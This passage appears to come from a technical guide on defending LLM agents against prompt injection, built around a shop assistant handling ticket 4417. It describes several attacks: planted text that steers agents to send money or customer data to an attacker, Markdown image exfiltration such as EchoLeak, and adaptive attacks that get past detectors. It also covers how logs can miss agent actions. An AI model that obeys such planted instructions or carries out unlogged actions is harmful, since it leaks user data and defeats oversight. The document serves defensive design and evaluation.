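Changing the format of the results can help somewhat. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo results, PIGuard's false positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, and it caught about as many attacks as before. But with the threshold set for 1% false positives, it still caught only 3.0% of attacks.

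Nearly all the detectors also missed most attacks that asked for an unrelated but harmless task. PIGuard caught 93% of these on BIPIA because of its training, and no other detector caught more than 39%. Such attacks can still waste an agent's time or leave the user's request unfinished.

The format of a web page also affects detection. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a small detector built for web pages scored an F1 of 98.3 out of 100 on raw HTML and about 93 on simplified versions of the same pages. Converting the pages to Markdown, a plain-text format, preserved every planted instruction but cut detection by 14 to 16 percentage points for subtler attacks, such as those that changed the user's stated preferences. Detection of explicit orders to ignore earlier instructions fell by only about four points.

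Attackers who adapt to a known detector succeed far more often than fixed tests like these suggest. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports attacks that got past every detector it tested, even in combination. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025) found that detection usually fell almost to zero. Detectors can still stop careless or opportunistic attacks.

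### What AgentDojo measures

The AgentDojo benchmark tests whether an agent finishes its work and whether an attacker succeeds, neither of which a detector's score shows. The first version pairs 97 user tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 attack cases (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, *AgentDojo*, 2024). For example, the user might ask the agent to pay a bill while planted text tells it to send as much money as possible to the attacker. By 2026 the benchmark had grown to more than 900 pairs, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

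After each run, ordinary code checks what changed in the simulated accounts, inboxes and calendars. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the grader because the planted text might mislead it as well. They report three measures:

- **Benign utility** is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack.
- **Utility under attack** is the share of attack cases in which the agent completes the user's task without doing anything the attacker wanted.
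- **Targeted attack success rate** is the share of attack cases in which the agent achieves the attacker's goal.

An agent that refused every task would have an attack success rate of zero, so these figures mean little on their own. Jia and colleagues add that AgentDojo contains hostile instructions and plain data but almost no helpful instructions. A detector that blocks every instruction therefore looks better on AgentDojo than it would in ordinary use. The newer AgentDyn benchmark, on which MetaPermit lost so many tasks, includes helpful instructions.

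### What to do after an alarm

The handler can block the flagged text, remove part of it, pass it on with a warning, or withdraw risky tools for the rest of the task. Wen and colleagues tested defences related to most of these options on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, a small, now old model. The last two rows show designs that keep outside text away from the main model.

| Defence | What it does | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attack success |
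|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | Passes everything on | 63.5% | 48.3% | 30.7% |
| PIGuard | Blocks flagged text | 43.3% | 16.4% | 0.9% |
| ProtectAI | Blocks flagged text | 40.6% | 24.0% | 6.8% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | 63.2% | 47.5% | 14.7% |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text as untrusted | 59.9% | 45.4% | 35.2% |
| Tool Filter | Limits the tools in advance | 61.5% | 50.7% | 8.3% |
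| CaMeL | Isolates outside text | 30.0% | 33.4% | 0.0% |
| AgentSys | Isolates outside text | 64.4% | 52.9% | 0.8% |

Blocking works well against attacks, but false positives stop legitimate work. At its normal threshold, PIGuard catches roughly three-quarters of AgentDojo's attacks, which helps explain why it did so much better here than in Liu's test at 1% false positives. But the agent completed only 16.4% of tasks under attack, compared with 48.3% with no defence. Someone could disrupt the shop by putting suspicious phrases in tickets so that the detector stops the work.

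Kachuee and colleagues describe a research request with an attack added to the end. Blocking the whole message stopped the attack, but the agent did no research. When the handler instead marked the input as untrusted, the agent ignored the attack and used one of the two research tools it needed.

Removing only the suspicious passage should save more of the work. In ticket 4417, the handler could delete the planted paragraph and keep the complaint above it. But when the rules in *SPILLWAY* find a clause that addresses the agent, they delete everything from there to the end of the tool result. If the attacker had put the planted paragraph first, they would have deleted the complaint too.

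Frequent cleaning also removes information that the agent needs. In one version of AgentSys, a language model deleted anything resembling an instruction from every tool result. The attack success rate fell to 0.2%, but even when there was no attack, the agent completed only 50.9% of tasks. The full system completed 64.4% because it cleaned a result only after a validator refused a suspicious tool call.

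Adding a warning leaves the text intact, so a false alarm does little harm. Claude Code's auto mode does this when its probe finds a possible injection. The evidence for this approach is mixed, and most of it is indirect because it comes from sandwiching and spotlighting, which apply to all outside text rather than only to text a detector has flagged. Sandwiching halved the attack success rate, but attacks succeeded slightly more often with spotlighting than with no defence.

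Models can also follow attacks they are able to recognise. *BrowseSafe++* tested 15 models separately on detecting injections and on real tasks. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged that same injection in the detection test. A warning during the task might have helped some of the models, but the result is a reason not to rely on warnings alone.

Withdrawing tools limits what a successful injection can do. After an alarm on ticket 4417, the shop's handler could disable `send_email` and `issue_refund` but still let the assistant summarise the complaint. If the alarm was false, a member of staff would have to issue the refund by hand. Tool Filter is the closest defence in the table, but it acts before any alarm. It has a model read the user's request and choose the tools needed. It cut attack success to 8.3% with little loss in completed tasks. Like Progent,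 it can't stop an attack that uses only the tools the task requires.

For a shop with a modest number of tickets, withdrawing the two risky tools seems the best response to most alarms. Withdrawing tools is harder when an unattended agent must send emails or make payments.

### Keeping outside text away from the main model

Isolation designs such as AgentSys keep outside text away from the model that makes the decisions. They don't need to recognise an injection, so Liu's findings about detectors don't apply to them.

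In AgentSys, the main agent must specify the information it needs before a tool runs. For ticket 4417, the fields might be the item, the fault and the date of the complaint, each with a data type. The handler then gives the ticket to a temporary worker, a separate run of the model that receives neither the user's request nor the main conversation. The worker fills in the fields, and ordinary code checks that its reply is valid structured data. The main agent receives only this reply, which might record that a lamp arrived cracked. The planted paragraph stays in the worker's context, which the handler then discards.

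Injected instructions can still mislead the worker, which can propose tool calls of its own. Before the worker can make a call that changes something, such as sending an email, a validator compares the call with the user's request and the list of earlier calls. The validator never receives the ticket. If it rejects the call, the handler cleans the ticket and lets the worker try again, up to a fixed limit.

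Isolation alone reduced attack success from 30.7% to 2.2%, but it cut task completion from 63.5% to 56.1%. Adding the validator and the cleaning step reduced attack success to 0.8% and raised task completion above the original 63.5%. Wen and colleagues suggest that the main agent benefits from a shorter context with less irrelevant text.

The developers also tried attacks aimed at the design itself, including instructions that told the worker to add extra fields to its reply. Automated attacks that improved with each attempt raised the attack success rate to 2.1% overall and 6.9% on banking tasks. This rise is modest compared with what adaptive attacks have achieved against detectors, but the developers were testing their own system.

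The extra model calls greatly increase token use. AgentSys used 3.25 million tokens on the benchmark, about four times as many as the undefended agent. CaMeL, which sends outside text to a model that can't use tools, used 6.09 million and, when there was no attack, completed fewer than half as many tasks as the undefended agent.

Kachuee and colleagues found a similar loss with FIDES, another isolation design. With GPT-5.6-Terra, FIDES cut attack success from 27.1% to 8.2%, but completed tasks also fell, from 50.0% to 43.3%. The loss was greatest on questions that the agent had to answer from retrieved documents, where accuracy dropped from 81.3% to 49.1%. Both comparisons come from teams with a competing system, so CaMeL and FIDES might do better if their own developers ran them.

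Stating the fields in advance works better for a refund than for open-ended research, where the agent may not know what it needs until it has read the document. Text fields are also a risk, because a field meant for a name can still contain an instruction. The staff member asked for a summary of ticket 4417, so at least one field must hold free text, and the worker that writes it has read the planted paragraph. A false claim or a link to the attacker's website could reach the answer through that field.

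## Cleaning the response before it leaves

Even if the shop's checks stop the planted email, the summary of ticket 4417 can still cause harm, because it might include the attacker's link or the customer's card number. A guard model could block the whole answer, but the staff member would then lose the summary and the confirmation of the refund. A sanitiser changes the risky part and passes on the rest.

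A guard returns a verdict, while a sanitiser returns new text. Some tools let the developer choose between the two. *AI Agent Security in 2026* describes one such tool, *Guardrails AI*, a library of checks. It can respond to a failed check by raising an error, fixing the text, filtering out part of it, withholding the answer or asking the model to try again.

A user may also never find out that a sanitiser removed a sentence from a summary, whereas a user who gets no answer knows that something went wrong and can complain. A sanitiser should therefore normally leave a visible marker where it removed something.

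### Finding personal data

Microsoft's open-source toolkit *Presidio* finds personal data by combining clues from the text's format, checksums, nearby words, and a model that recognises names.

Detecting data by its format works well when the data has a regular shape. An email address has an @ sign and a domain, and a payment card number usually has 16 digits. But many other numbers have 16 digits, so detectors also apply the Luhn checksum, a calculation that a genuine card number must satisfy. Starting from the right, the detector doubles every second digit and subtracts 9 from any result above 9. It then adds up all the digits, and the total must be a multiple of 10.

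Suppose the shop's order numbers start with the date, and the lamp's order is 2026 1118 0000 7313. The Luhn total is 40, a multiple of 10, so the order number passes. Whatever the first 15 digits are, exactly one of the ten possible last digits passes, so a detector that checks only length and checksum would redact about a tenth of the shop's order numbers. The detector could also check the opening digits, since the main card networks don't issue numbers starting with 2026, but that wouldn't help a shop whose order numbers start with 4, as Visa's do.

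Nearby words can help when a number is ambiguous. The word "card" just before 16 digits makes a card number more likely, and "order" makes it less likely. Microsoft gives the example of a driver's licence number, which could be any nine digits, and warns that Presidio can still flag the wrong numbers even when it uses context.

Tools that detect personal data can perform badly on text full of ordinary numbers. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) reports that Presidio found 74.7% of the personal data in maths tutoring transcripts, but only 25.4% of what it flagged was personal data. Language models given information about which parts of a transcript were mathematical produced up to 90% fewer false positives while finding about as much personal data.

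Names have no fixed format, so detectors find them with named-entity recognition, in which a model labels words as people, places or organisations. In *Redacting Personal Data*, Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues (2026) measured how much this technique adds to detection. They generated 100 CVs containing 900 items of personal data and ran four detectors on them. All four also searched for the name of the CV's owner, which the system already knew.

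The detector that used only patterns and the known name caught 88.9% of the items. All 100 items it missed were names of referees, whom the system had no record of. The three detectors with a name-recognition model caught every item. The fastest of these took a median of 13 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with a model call of about nine seconds. In the shop, the known-name search would find the customer's name but miss the name of a neighbour who signed for the parcel.

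The perfect scores come from an easy test, though, because the CVs shared one layout and used only five referees' names. The researchers also had to add a list of exceptions because the model had labelled "jack" in "pallet jack" as a person.

*REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) used a much harder test, with 51 types of personal data in 25 languages. On a sample of 1,000 generated records, Presidio found 23% of the items written out in full and 2% of the partial ones, such as an initial with a surname or the last four digits of an identity number. GPT-4.1 found 78% of the partial items and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 84%. Presidio found only 7% of a third group, which the benchmark calls obfuscated. That group includes text someone had already replaced with "[NAME]", so missing it may do no harm.

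Presidio's low scores partly reflect types of data and languages that an English-speaking shop would rarely need to detect. The gap on partial items is still large enough to matter, but a shop could narrow it by using a language model for free text and patterns for email addresses and card numbers.

A smaller model may be a reasonable compromise. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, released in 2026, can run on the operator's own machine, so the data doesn't have to leave it. Vats and colleagues measured its F1 score at 0.51 when any overlap with the right text counted and 0.17 when the boundaries had to match exactly. That difference matters for a sanitiser because removing only roughly the right text can leave half an address behind.

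### Finding secrets

Passwords and access keys need their own detectors. Many keys start with a fixed prefix that identifies the service, which makes them easy to match. Vallum, an open-source tool that sits between coding agents and the command line, searches for more than 30 such formats. For other keys it looks for strings that seem random. The usual measure is entropy:

H = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

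p(c) is the fraction of the string's characters that are c. A string of one character repeated 32 times scores 0 bits, and a string of 32 different characters scores 5. Parcel tracking codes can also score highly, so Vallum redacts a random-looking string only if it appears in a suitable context.

Vallum found every secret in the sample in its developer's tests, but the developer still describes the redaction as best-effort. These detectors look for an unbroken string, so they can miss a password that the model spells out in words, encodes, or splits between two sentences. The handler could also search for the exact value of each secret it holds, but rewording defeats that too. It is safer to keep secrets out of the model's context. If only the handler's code holds the shop's payment key, the model can't repeat it in any form.

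### What to put in the gap

Once a detector has found something, the sanitiser has to decide what to put in its place. These are the main choices for a phone number:

| Method | What the reader gets | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Redact | [REDACTED] | Two different numbers look the same |
| Mask | ••••• •••123 | Part of the number remains |
| Numbered placeholder | [PHONE_1] | The handler must store the real value |
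| Generated substitute | 07700 900456 | Someone might ring it |
| Encrypt | A string of random-looking characters | Anyone with the key can reverse it |

Presidio uses placeholders by default, according to *SurrogateShield* (2026), and can generate substitutes instead. Microsoft's *Presidio Anonymizer* also offers encryption.

Numbered placeholders suit text that a model still has to work with, because [PERSON_1] and [PERSON_2] stay distinct and the handler can restore the names afterwards. But in the system that Yashwant and colleagues built, "Andre Kowalczyk" becomes [PERSON_1] and "Andre" alone becomes [PERSON_2], so the model might treat one man as two.

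The right choice also depends on who receives the text. A staff member may need the customer's phone number to arrange a collection, but it should not appear in an email to a supplier.

### Links, images and other markup

Models usually write their answers in Markdown, where a few punctuation marks produce headings, links and images. The program that displays the answer turns these marks into a web page, which can do things that plain text cannot.

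The main danger is a remote image. When a page contains one, the browser requests it from the image's address, normally without asking the user. The address can contain extra text, which the server's operator receives. If planted instructions lead the model to write an image whose address includes a customer's details, displaying the answer sends those details to the attacker.

Willison, in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, calls this Markdown exfiltration. The model made no tool call, so the shop's email rule never applied and a judge had no action to assess. Microsoft (2025) adds that an ordinary link can also carry data out, although the user has to click it. Some chat programs fetch a preview of every link, which can send the data without a click.

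EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows what such a leak could expose. Copilot can search a worker's files and messages. Goldman (2025) reported in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* that an attacker could reach internal emails, spreadsheets and chats just by sending the worker an email, even if the worker didn't click anything. Aim Security, the security company that found the flaw, called it the first known attack of this kind on an AI agent.

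Aim reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft tried to fix it in April, found related problems in May, and finished the fix before Aim published its findings on 11 June. TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot targeted in first “zero-click” attack on an AI agent* reports that Microsoft made the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft told Goldman that the flaw had not affected any customers. The entry in GCVE (2025), a public database of software flaws, records no exploitation. It classifies EchoLeak as a long-established type of flaw, the failure to neutralise special characters in output that another program will act on.

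Neutralising this markup is easier than recognising an injection, because the sanitiser doesn't have to work out what anyone intended. It can take several steps:

- Replace characters such as `<` with codes that the browser displays as text.
- Keep only approved kinds of formatting, such as bold and lists, and discard the rest.
- Remove images unless they come from the operator's own site.
- Turn links to unapproved sites into plain text.

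Microsoft blocks known routes like these with fixed rules. It argues that such a rule can guarantee that a particular attack fails even when the model has followed the attacker's instructions, but the guarantee covers only that route. For example, a list of approved sites gives little protection if an approved site forwards requests elsewhere. Microsoft has had to patch further leaks in Copilot since EchoLeak, including one in August 2026, according to the OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026).

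Stripping markup has a drawback too. A customer's photograph of the cracked lamp would disappear from the summary if it were hosted on an outside website. The shop could avoid this by copying uploaded photographs to its own server and showing them from there.

A spreadsheet may treat any cell that begins with an equals sign as a formula, so an answer that staff export to a spreadsheet needs different cleaning from one they read in a browser.

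### Code and database queries

Some answers contain code that another program will run. If the shop adds a feature that turns a question about sales into a database query, the handler should check that query as carefully as a tool call, because running it is an action.

If the response is a database query, the check can parse it and allow only a single statement that reads from approved tables. The query should also run under a read-only database account, in case the check is wrong. Blocking a query that fails the check is better than repairing it, because deleting one condition from a query that selects a customer's orders might leave a query that selects every customer's orders.

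Shell commands are harder to check because the same command can take many forms. Vallum first unwraps common disguises, such as encoded text or a command hidden inside another command. It then compares the result with a short list of dangerous patterns and, by default, asks the user about any match. ClawGuard, a security system for agents by Zhao and colleagues, does something similar. If a command still seems heavily disguised, ClawGuard sends it to the user even when no rule forbids it. Vallum's developer says that a determined attacker can get around this kind of text matching and that it is no substitute for isolating the program.

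### Cleaning tool calls as well as answers

Text can leave a handler through tool calls as well as answers. ClawGuard, which Zhao and colleagues published in April 2026, also cleans the arguments of every tool call before the call runs, to stop secrets from reaching an outside service. It then cleans the result before the model receives it, to remove secrets that the model might later repeat.

ClawGuard then applies its permission rules to the cleaned call. With all its parts working together, it raised the share of attacks that failed, averaged over five models:

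| Benchmark | Where the attack was planted | No defence | ClawGuard |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| SkillInject | Skill files | 56.7% | 86.7% |
| MCPTox | Tool descriptions | 62.1% | 89.5% |
| MCPSecurityBench | Tool descriptions and results | 75.9% | 94.2% |

At least 99% of attacks failed on three benchmarks that placed them in web pages and local files. Agents completed 87.4% as many ordinary tasks as before when ClawGuard refused every action that needed approval, and 95.1% as many when a user could approve up to three actions per task.

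Zhao and colleagues did not measure the sanitiser separately, and it may have contributed little to these results. In their worked example, planted text leads an agent to try to send a private key to an outsider. The sanitiser finds nothing to remove, because the command names the file that holds the key but doesn't contain the key. The permission rules block the call. If the agent had read the file first, the sanitiser could have removed the key from the result.

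ClawGuard's standard patterns also cover only credentials, such as access keys and database passwords. Its sanitiser would leave an email full of customer records unchanged unless the shop added patterns for personal data.

Redaction can break the agent's next step. Zhao and colleagues describe a user who supplies an access key and asks for a script that uses it. ClawGuard replaces the key with a placeholder, and the user puts the real key back before running the script. If the agent had tried to run the script itself, the service would have rejected the placeholder.

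The shop would have the same problem with email. Suppose the sanitiser replaces the customer's address with [EMAIL_1] in the result of `look_up_customer`. The model then proposes an email to [EMAIL_1], and the shop's rule blocks it because the recipient doesn't match the address on the account. The handler can fix this by restoring the real address before the rule runs, but it should restore values only in the fields that need them. If it also filled in placeholders in the message body, an attacker could use planted text to collect the details the sanitiser had hidden.

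### Answers that appear as the model writes them

Most assistants display an answer while the model is still writing it. This makes sanitising harder, because the handler can't take back text that someone has read or an image request that a browser has sent. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* describes a 2026 Copilot flaw in which Microsoft's software neutralised the markup only after the answer was complete, when the browser had already acted on it.

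The simplest solution is to hold back the whole answer until the checks finish, but the user then waits longer for the first word. A handler can instead hold back a short stretch of text. To catch a card number, it must hold at least as many characters as a full card number contains, or the first half could appear before the second half arrives. It can hold back a link or image from the opening mark until the closing mark arrives.

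Harmful content needs a different method because it may have no recognisable format. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, built a small guard model that reads the request and the answer so far, and gives each new token a probability that the answer has become unsafe. If p(t) is the probability at token t, the guard signals a stop at the first token where:

p(t) ≥ 0.975, or both p(t − 1) ≥ 0.70 and p(t) ≥ 0.70

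For example, scores of 0.20, 0.75, 0.40, 0.72 and 0.81 trigger a stop at the fifth token. The lone 0.75 has no effect, so a brief spike doesn't trigger a stop. A single score of 0.98 would be enough, because a harmful answer may be only a few words long. Later tokens can't reverse the guard's signal. The application determines whether to cut the answer off, replace the rest or send it for review.

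The error rates, pooled over 12,347 English responses from six test sets, are fairly high:

| Test set | False positive rate | Miss rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| All six together | 14.3% | 19.5% |
| HarmBench | 0.0% | 7.0% |
| XSTest-Response | 5.4% | 6.4% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 27.0% | 7.9% |
| WildGuardTest | 4.9% | 30.1% |

Some of these errors may come from wrong labels in the test sets. The team reviewed 3,107 errors from an earlier version and judged that about a fifth had this cause. As with other guards, the shop should also see fewer false alarms than these tests suggest. HaloGuard's average accuracy roughly matched that of the best guards that wait for the full answer. The team chose the two thresholds using the same test sets, but choosing them on one half and testing on the other lowered the score only slightly.

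The guard is weaker at timing its alerts. The first version had mostly learned to judge the request rather than the answer. When the team tested it on pairs of answers to the same request, one safe throughout and one that turned harmful partway, it handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly and typically flagged harm 40 tokens before it began. Further training on matched pairs made the guard use the answer, but that version did worse on the standard tests, so the team released an average of the two models. In an earlier round of this work, averaging reduced detection of harm that began partway through an answer from 72.6% to 47.6%.

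Even when the guard correctly stops a response, some harmful text has already appeared, so Lenin and colleagues advise operators to hold back a short buffer of text where no leak is acceptable. The guard is fast enough for a normal conversation. On one high-end chip, it took about 24 milliseconds to score the next token of 64 answers at once. It doesn't look for personal data, so an operator would still need a separate detector for that.

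### The summary of ticket 4417

The shop's summaries are short, so it can hold back each one until the sanitiser has finished. Suppose the customer typed a card number into the ticket, and the planted paragraph led the model to add a link and a remote image. The sanitiser might treat the draft as follows:

| In the draft | What the sanitiser does | What the member of staff gets |
|---|---|---|
| The cracked lamp and the £45 refund | Leaves it | The same text |
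| The customer's card number | Masks it | The last four digits |
| The customer's phone number | Leaves it, because staff may use it | The full number |
| Order 2026 1118 0000 7313 | Finds it in the shop's order records and leaves it | The full number |
| A link to an unknown website | Disables it | "[link removed]" |
| A remote image | Removes it before the page loads | "[image removed]" |

The order number stays in the response only because the sanitiser checks the shop's records before it applies the card pattern. The "[link removed]" marker also gives the staff member a reason to open the original ticket, where they might notice the planted paragraph.

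If the model repeated a false refund policy planted in the ticket, the sanitiser would pass it to the member of staff unchanged, because the policy contains no personal data, secrets or markup.

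## The audit record and the actions it misses

Suppose the staff member notices the "[link removed]" marker, opens ticket 4417 and finds the planted paragraph. The shop then needs to know whether the assistant sent customer records to anyone, and whether other tickets contained the same text. The on-screen summary doesn't include this information, but the audit record might.

### What the record is for

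The most obvious use of the record is to reconstruct an incident like this, but teams also use it to tune their checks. If the injection scanner allowed a ticket containing planted text, and the permission rules then blocked an email which that text had prompted, the team can add the scanner's miss to its tests. Teams can also use the record to find patterns across many commands, and auditors can use it as evidence of whether the shop followed its own policy.

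But the record can prevent harm only if a person or a program reads it before the next action takes effect. To catch a second refund for the same lamp, the shop's rules would have to include this check, which adds a delay. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports that two kinds of query on a log of 50,000 lines took 164 and 676 milliseconds, and that the delay grew with the log. A shop that checks earlier refunds before each new one would want an indexed database instead of a plain file.

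### What an entry contains

When the rules refuse the planted email, the shop might store the entry below. The values are illustrative, and real hashes are much longer.

```
Entry             53
Time              2026-12-02 10:14:09
Command           c-8821, from staff member 31
Model             assistant model, version 4.2
Policy            version 7
Request           hash 5c1e
Latest input      ticket 4417, hash b7d0
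Proposed call     send_email
  recipient       [encrypted]
  message         hash 91fa
Verdicts
  content guard   allow   P(unsafe) 0.02, threshold 0.50
  injection scan  allow   score 0.31, threshold 0.50
  rule layer      block   recipient is not the customer's address
Executed          no
Result            none; refusal returned to the model
Previous hash     e93b
Entry hash        40d2
```

A hash is a short value that a program computes from data. The same text always gives the same hash, and even a small change to the text gives a different one. With only the hash in the log, not the text, the shop can later confirm that its stored copy of ticket 4417 is the version the model received.

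The team can use the scores to work out what another threshold would have done. A threshold of 0.30 would have caught this ticket. Before lowering the threshold to 0.30, the team can count how many harmless tickets also scored above that value.

Without the policy version, someone investigating a December email in March might check it against the shop's newer rules. A full entry would also include the versions of any guard or judge models, because an update can change their verdicts. When a call runs, the entry also needs the result, such as the payment company's reference number, because an allowed refund can still fail.

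The arguments matter as much as the tool's name. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, criticises a draft internet standard for agent identity because its minimum audit fields include the requested action but not the arguments that determine the action's effect. An entry that met the minimum could record that the assistant tried to send an email but omit the recipient, which is the first thing the shop would want to know.

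Approvals need the same precision. *The Ticket That Tells the Agent What to Do* (Stevens, 2026) describes a support agent in which a single hash ties each approval to the employee, the task, the ticket and the exact arguments. If the shop used this method and a supervisor approved a £45 refund, the approval would not match a later call for £120.

Which program recorded the approval also matters. In a hypothetical case Zhao uses for teaching, an agent's chat interface logs that a user confirmed an email, but the separate server that issues permissions has no matching grant. The log entry is evidence that the interface registered a confirmation under the user's account, but not that the user had authorised the email's recipient and attachment. Neither record could show what the user understood.

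### Patterns across commands

Suppose 40 tickets from different accounts each lead the assistant to propose an email to the same outside address. Each entry records one refused call, so anyone reading a single entry would conclude that the rules had worked. Someone who reads all 40 would realise that an attacker is trying different wordings and may eventually find a route the rules don't cover. A program that counts refused emails by recipient can alert a person or disable `send_email` after the first few.

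In *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest what to record for 14 kinds of threat. For injected instructions, they would log which documents the model retrieved, where each came from and a hash of each passage. A team could then look for documents that often precede a safety violation, or that changed unexpectedly. For disguised text, they would count invisible characters and compare the number of tokens with the number of characters, since disguised words often break into many rare tokens.

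This position paper argues for monitoring but doesn't test it. Some of the signals would also raise false alarms. For example, Zhang and colleagues flag a document as suspicious when it dominates the search results in unrelated sessions, but the shop's own returns policy would probably do that every day.

### Hash chains

An attacker who breaks into the shop's systems might edit the log to hide what happened. Append-only storage makes this harder by accepting new entries but refusing changes and deletions. An administrator with full control of the storage could still alter it, so many systems also link the entries in a hash chain. Each entry's hash depends on its own content and on the hash before it:

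hash(n) = H(hash(n − 1), entry n)

Here H is a standard hash function such as SHA-256. Three entries from the shop's log might look like this:

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Entry hash |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 51 | `look_up_customer`, allowed | 7a1c | c604 |
| 52 | `issue_refund` for £45, allowed | c604 | e93b |
| 53 | `send_email` to an outside address, blocked | e93b | 40d2 |

If an intruder changes £45 to £120 in entry 52, the entry no longer matches its recorded hash, e93b, and anyone who recalculates the chain will find the mismatch. If the intruder also updates that hash, entry 53 no longer matches its own, and so on to the end of the log.

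An intruder who can rewrite the whole log can recalculate every hash, because the formula is public. The shop therefore needs to keep a copy of a recent hash where the intruder can't reach it. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), which describes a defence for robots controlled by language models, recommends signing the latest hash at intervals or storing it with a separate trusted service. An intruder can still remove or rewrite anything added since the last copy without being detected immediately. *AuthGuard-R* suggests making a copy after every privileged action in a high-risk system, and at the end of each mission in a low-risk simulator.

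Without an outside copy of the log, a chain check also can't detect entries deleted from the end. If someone deletes entry 53, entries 51 and 52 still form a valid chain. The chain check in *PerceptFence* (2026), a privacy filter for assistants that view a user's screen, accepts a shortened log and even an empty one, as the paper acknowledges.

Chaining adds very little delay or data. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a median delay of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, so a run with a thousand events would produce about half a megabyte.

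But a chain can't reveal an event that the handler never recorded. If the handler had sent the email without writing an entry, the rest of the log would still pass every check. Entries can go missing even without an attacker. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* reports that a log lost 9.66% of its entries when two processes wrote to it at the same time and 31.32% when eight did, all without an error message. A busy shop could avoid this by sending every entry through one process or by using a database that handles simultaneous writes.

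### Complete logs and private data

A complete record of ticket 4417 would contain the customer's name, address, phone number and perhaps a card number. The log would then hold another copy of the shop's most sensitive data, and staff who investigate incidents might be able to read records they have no other reason to open.

One solution is to record decisions without the text behind them. PerceptFence records the verdicts but not the words on the user's screen. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* suggests keeping the full text in separate storage and putting only its hash in the log. The shop can then restrict access to the text and delete it sooner.

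A plain hash doesn't always hide the original value. UK mobile numbers have 11 digits and begin with 07, so there are at most a billion of them, and a computer can quickly hash them all and look for a match. A keyed hash, which also depends on a secret, prevents this as long as the secret stays safe.

Deletion causes a different problem, because removing an entry breaks the chain. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a permission gateway that encrypts the sensitive parts of each stored entry. When someone asks for their data to be deleted, the gateway clears the encrypted text but leaves the row in place, so the chain stays intact. This works only if the chain covers a hash of the text rather than the text itself.

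Leaving out the text makes the log less useful for tuning, because nobody can tell from a hash whether a block was a mistake. A reasonable compromise for the shop is to redact card numbers and secrets, keep the remaining text of blocked items for a few weeks with restricted access, and keep the verdicts longer.

### What the EU AI Act requires

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, will require high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to finding risks and substantial changes to the system, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to monitoring by the organisation that uses the system.

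This duty does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed it. Under the original Act, all the rules would have applied by 2 August 2027. The record-keeping duty now starts on one of two dates:

- **2 December 2027** for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as screening job applicants.
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

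A system already in use on the starting date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use a high-risk system to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. The same minimum applies to the provider, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

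A shop assistant that issues small refunds is probably not high-risk, so none of this would apply to it. A company that used a similar command handler to rank job applicants would probably have to comply.

The Act doesn't specify most of what the log must contain. It lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Technical standards should eventually specify the details for other systems. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards supporting the high-risk rules, on quality management, was ready. Zhao lists a European logging standard as still awaiting approval in September.

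Zhao also argues that complying with Article 12 would not be enough to settle a dispute. The article requires events to be recordable but doesn't specify who should write the records or which ones would prove a claim such as "a person approves every external email".

### When the handler is the only witness

Usually only the program that runs the agent writes the audit record. *Hearsay* (2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found that this was true of all of them. If the program omits something or records it incorrectly, an auditor has nothing to check the record against.

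*Hearsay* tested how much this matters by having five such programs run 14 tasks, then asking language models and a panel of people to read the records. The readers could name what had gone wrong in up to nine runs out of ten, so the records were useful for diagnosis. But even the best reader noticed only half of the changes the researchers had made to the records. According to Zhao, a hash chain that the program kept about itself flagged none of the 28 omissions and fabrications planted in the same study, while a log kept outside the program flagged all 28.

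The shop can compare its own record with some outside logs it already has. The payment company lists every refund, and the email provider lists every message it delivers. If a refund appears only in the payment company's list, the handler may have failed to record it. A refund that appears only in the handler's log may have failed or never happened.

A mismatch doesn't identify its cause. In Zhao's teaching case, a mail gateway lists four emails and the agent's log lists three. The agent may have sent the fourth by an unlogged route, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. The shop could rule out the last explanation by giving the agent an account that no person uses.

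A claim about the assistant is much easier to disprove than to support. One refund over £100 would disprove the claim that every refund stayed within the limit. To support the claim, the shop needs evidence that no refund is missing from the records it checked.

Two logs can also both miss the same action. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, applies capture-recapture, a method that ecologists use to count animals. In its simplest form, the estimate is:

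total actions ≈ (actions in log A × actions in log B) / actions in both logs

Suppose the handler logged 90 emails, the provider logged 80, and 72 appear in both logs. The estimated total is 90 × 80 / 72 = 100 emails. The two logs contain 98 different emails, so about two are probably missing from both. The formula assumes that an email missing from one log is no more likely than any other to be missing from the second.

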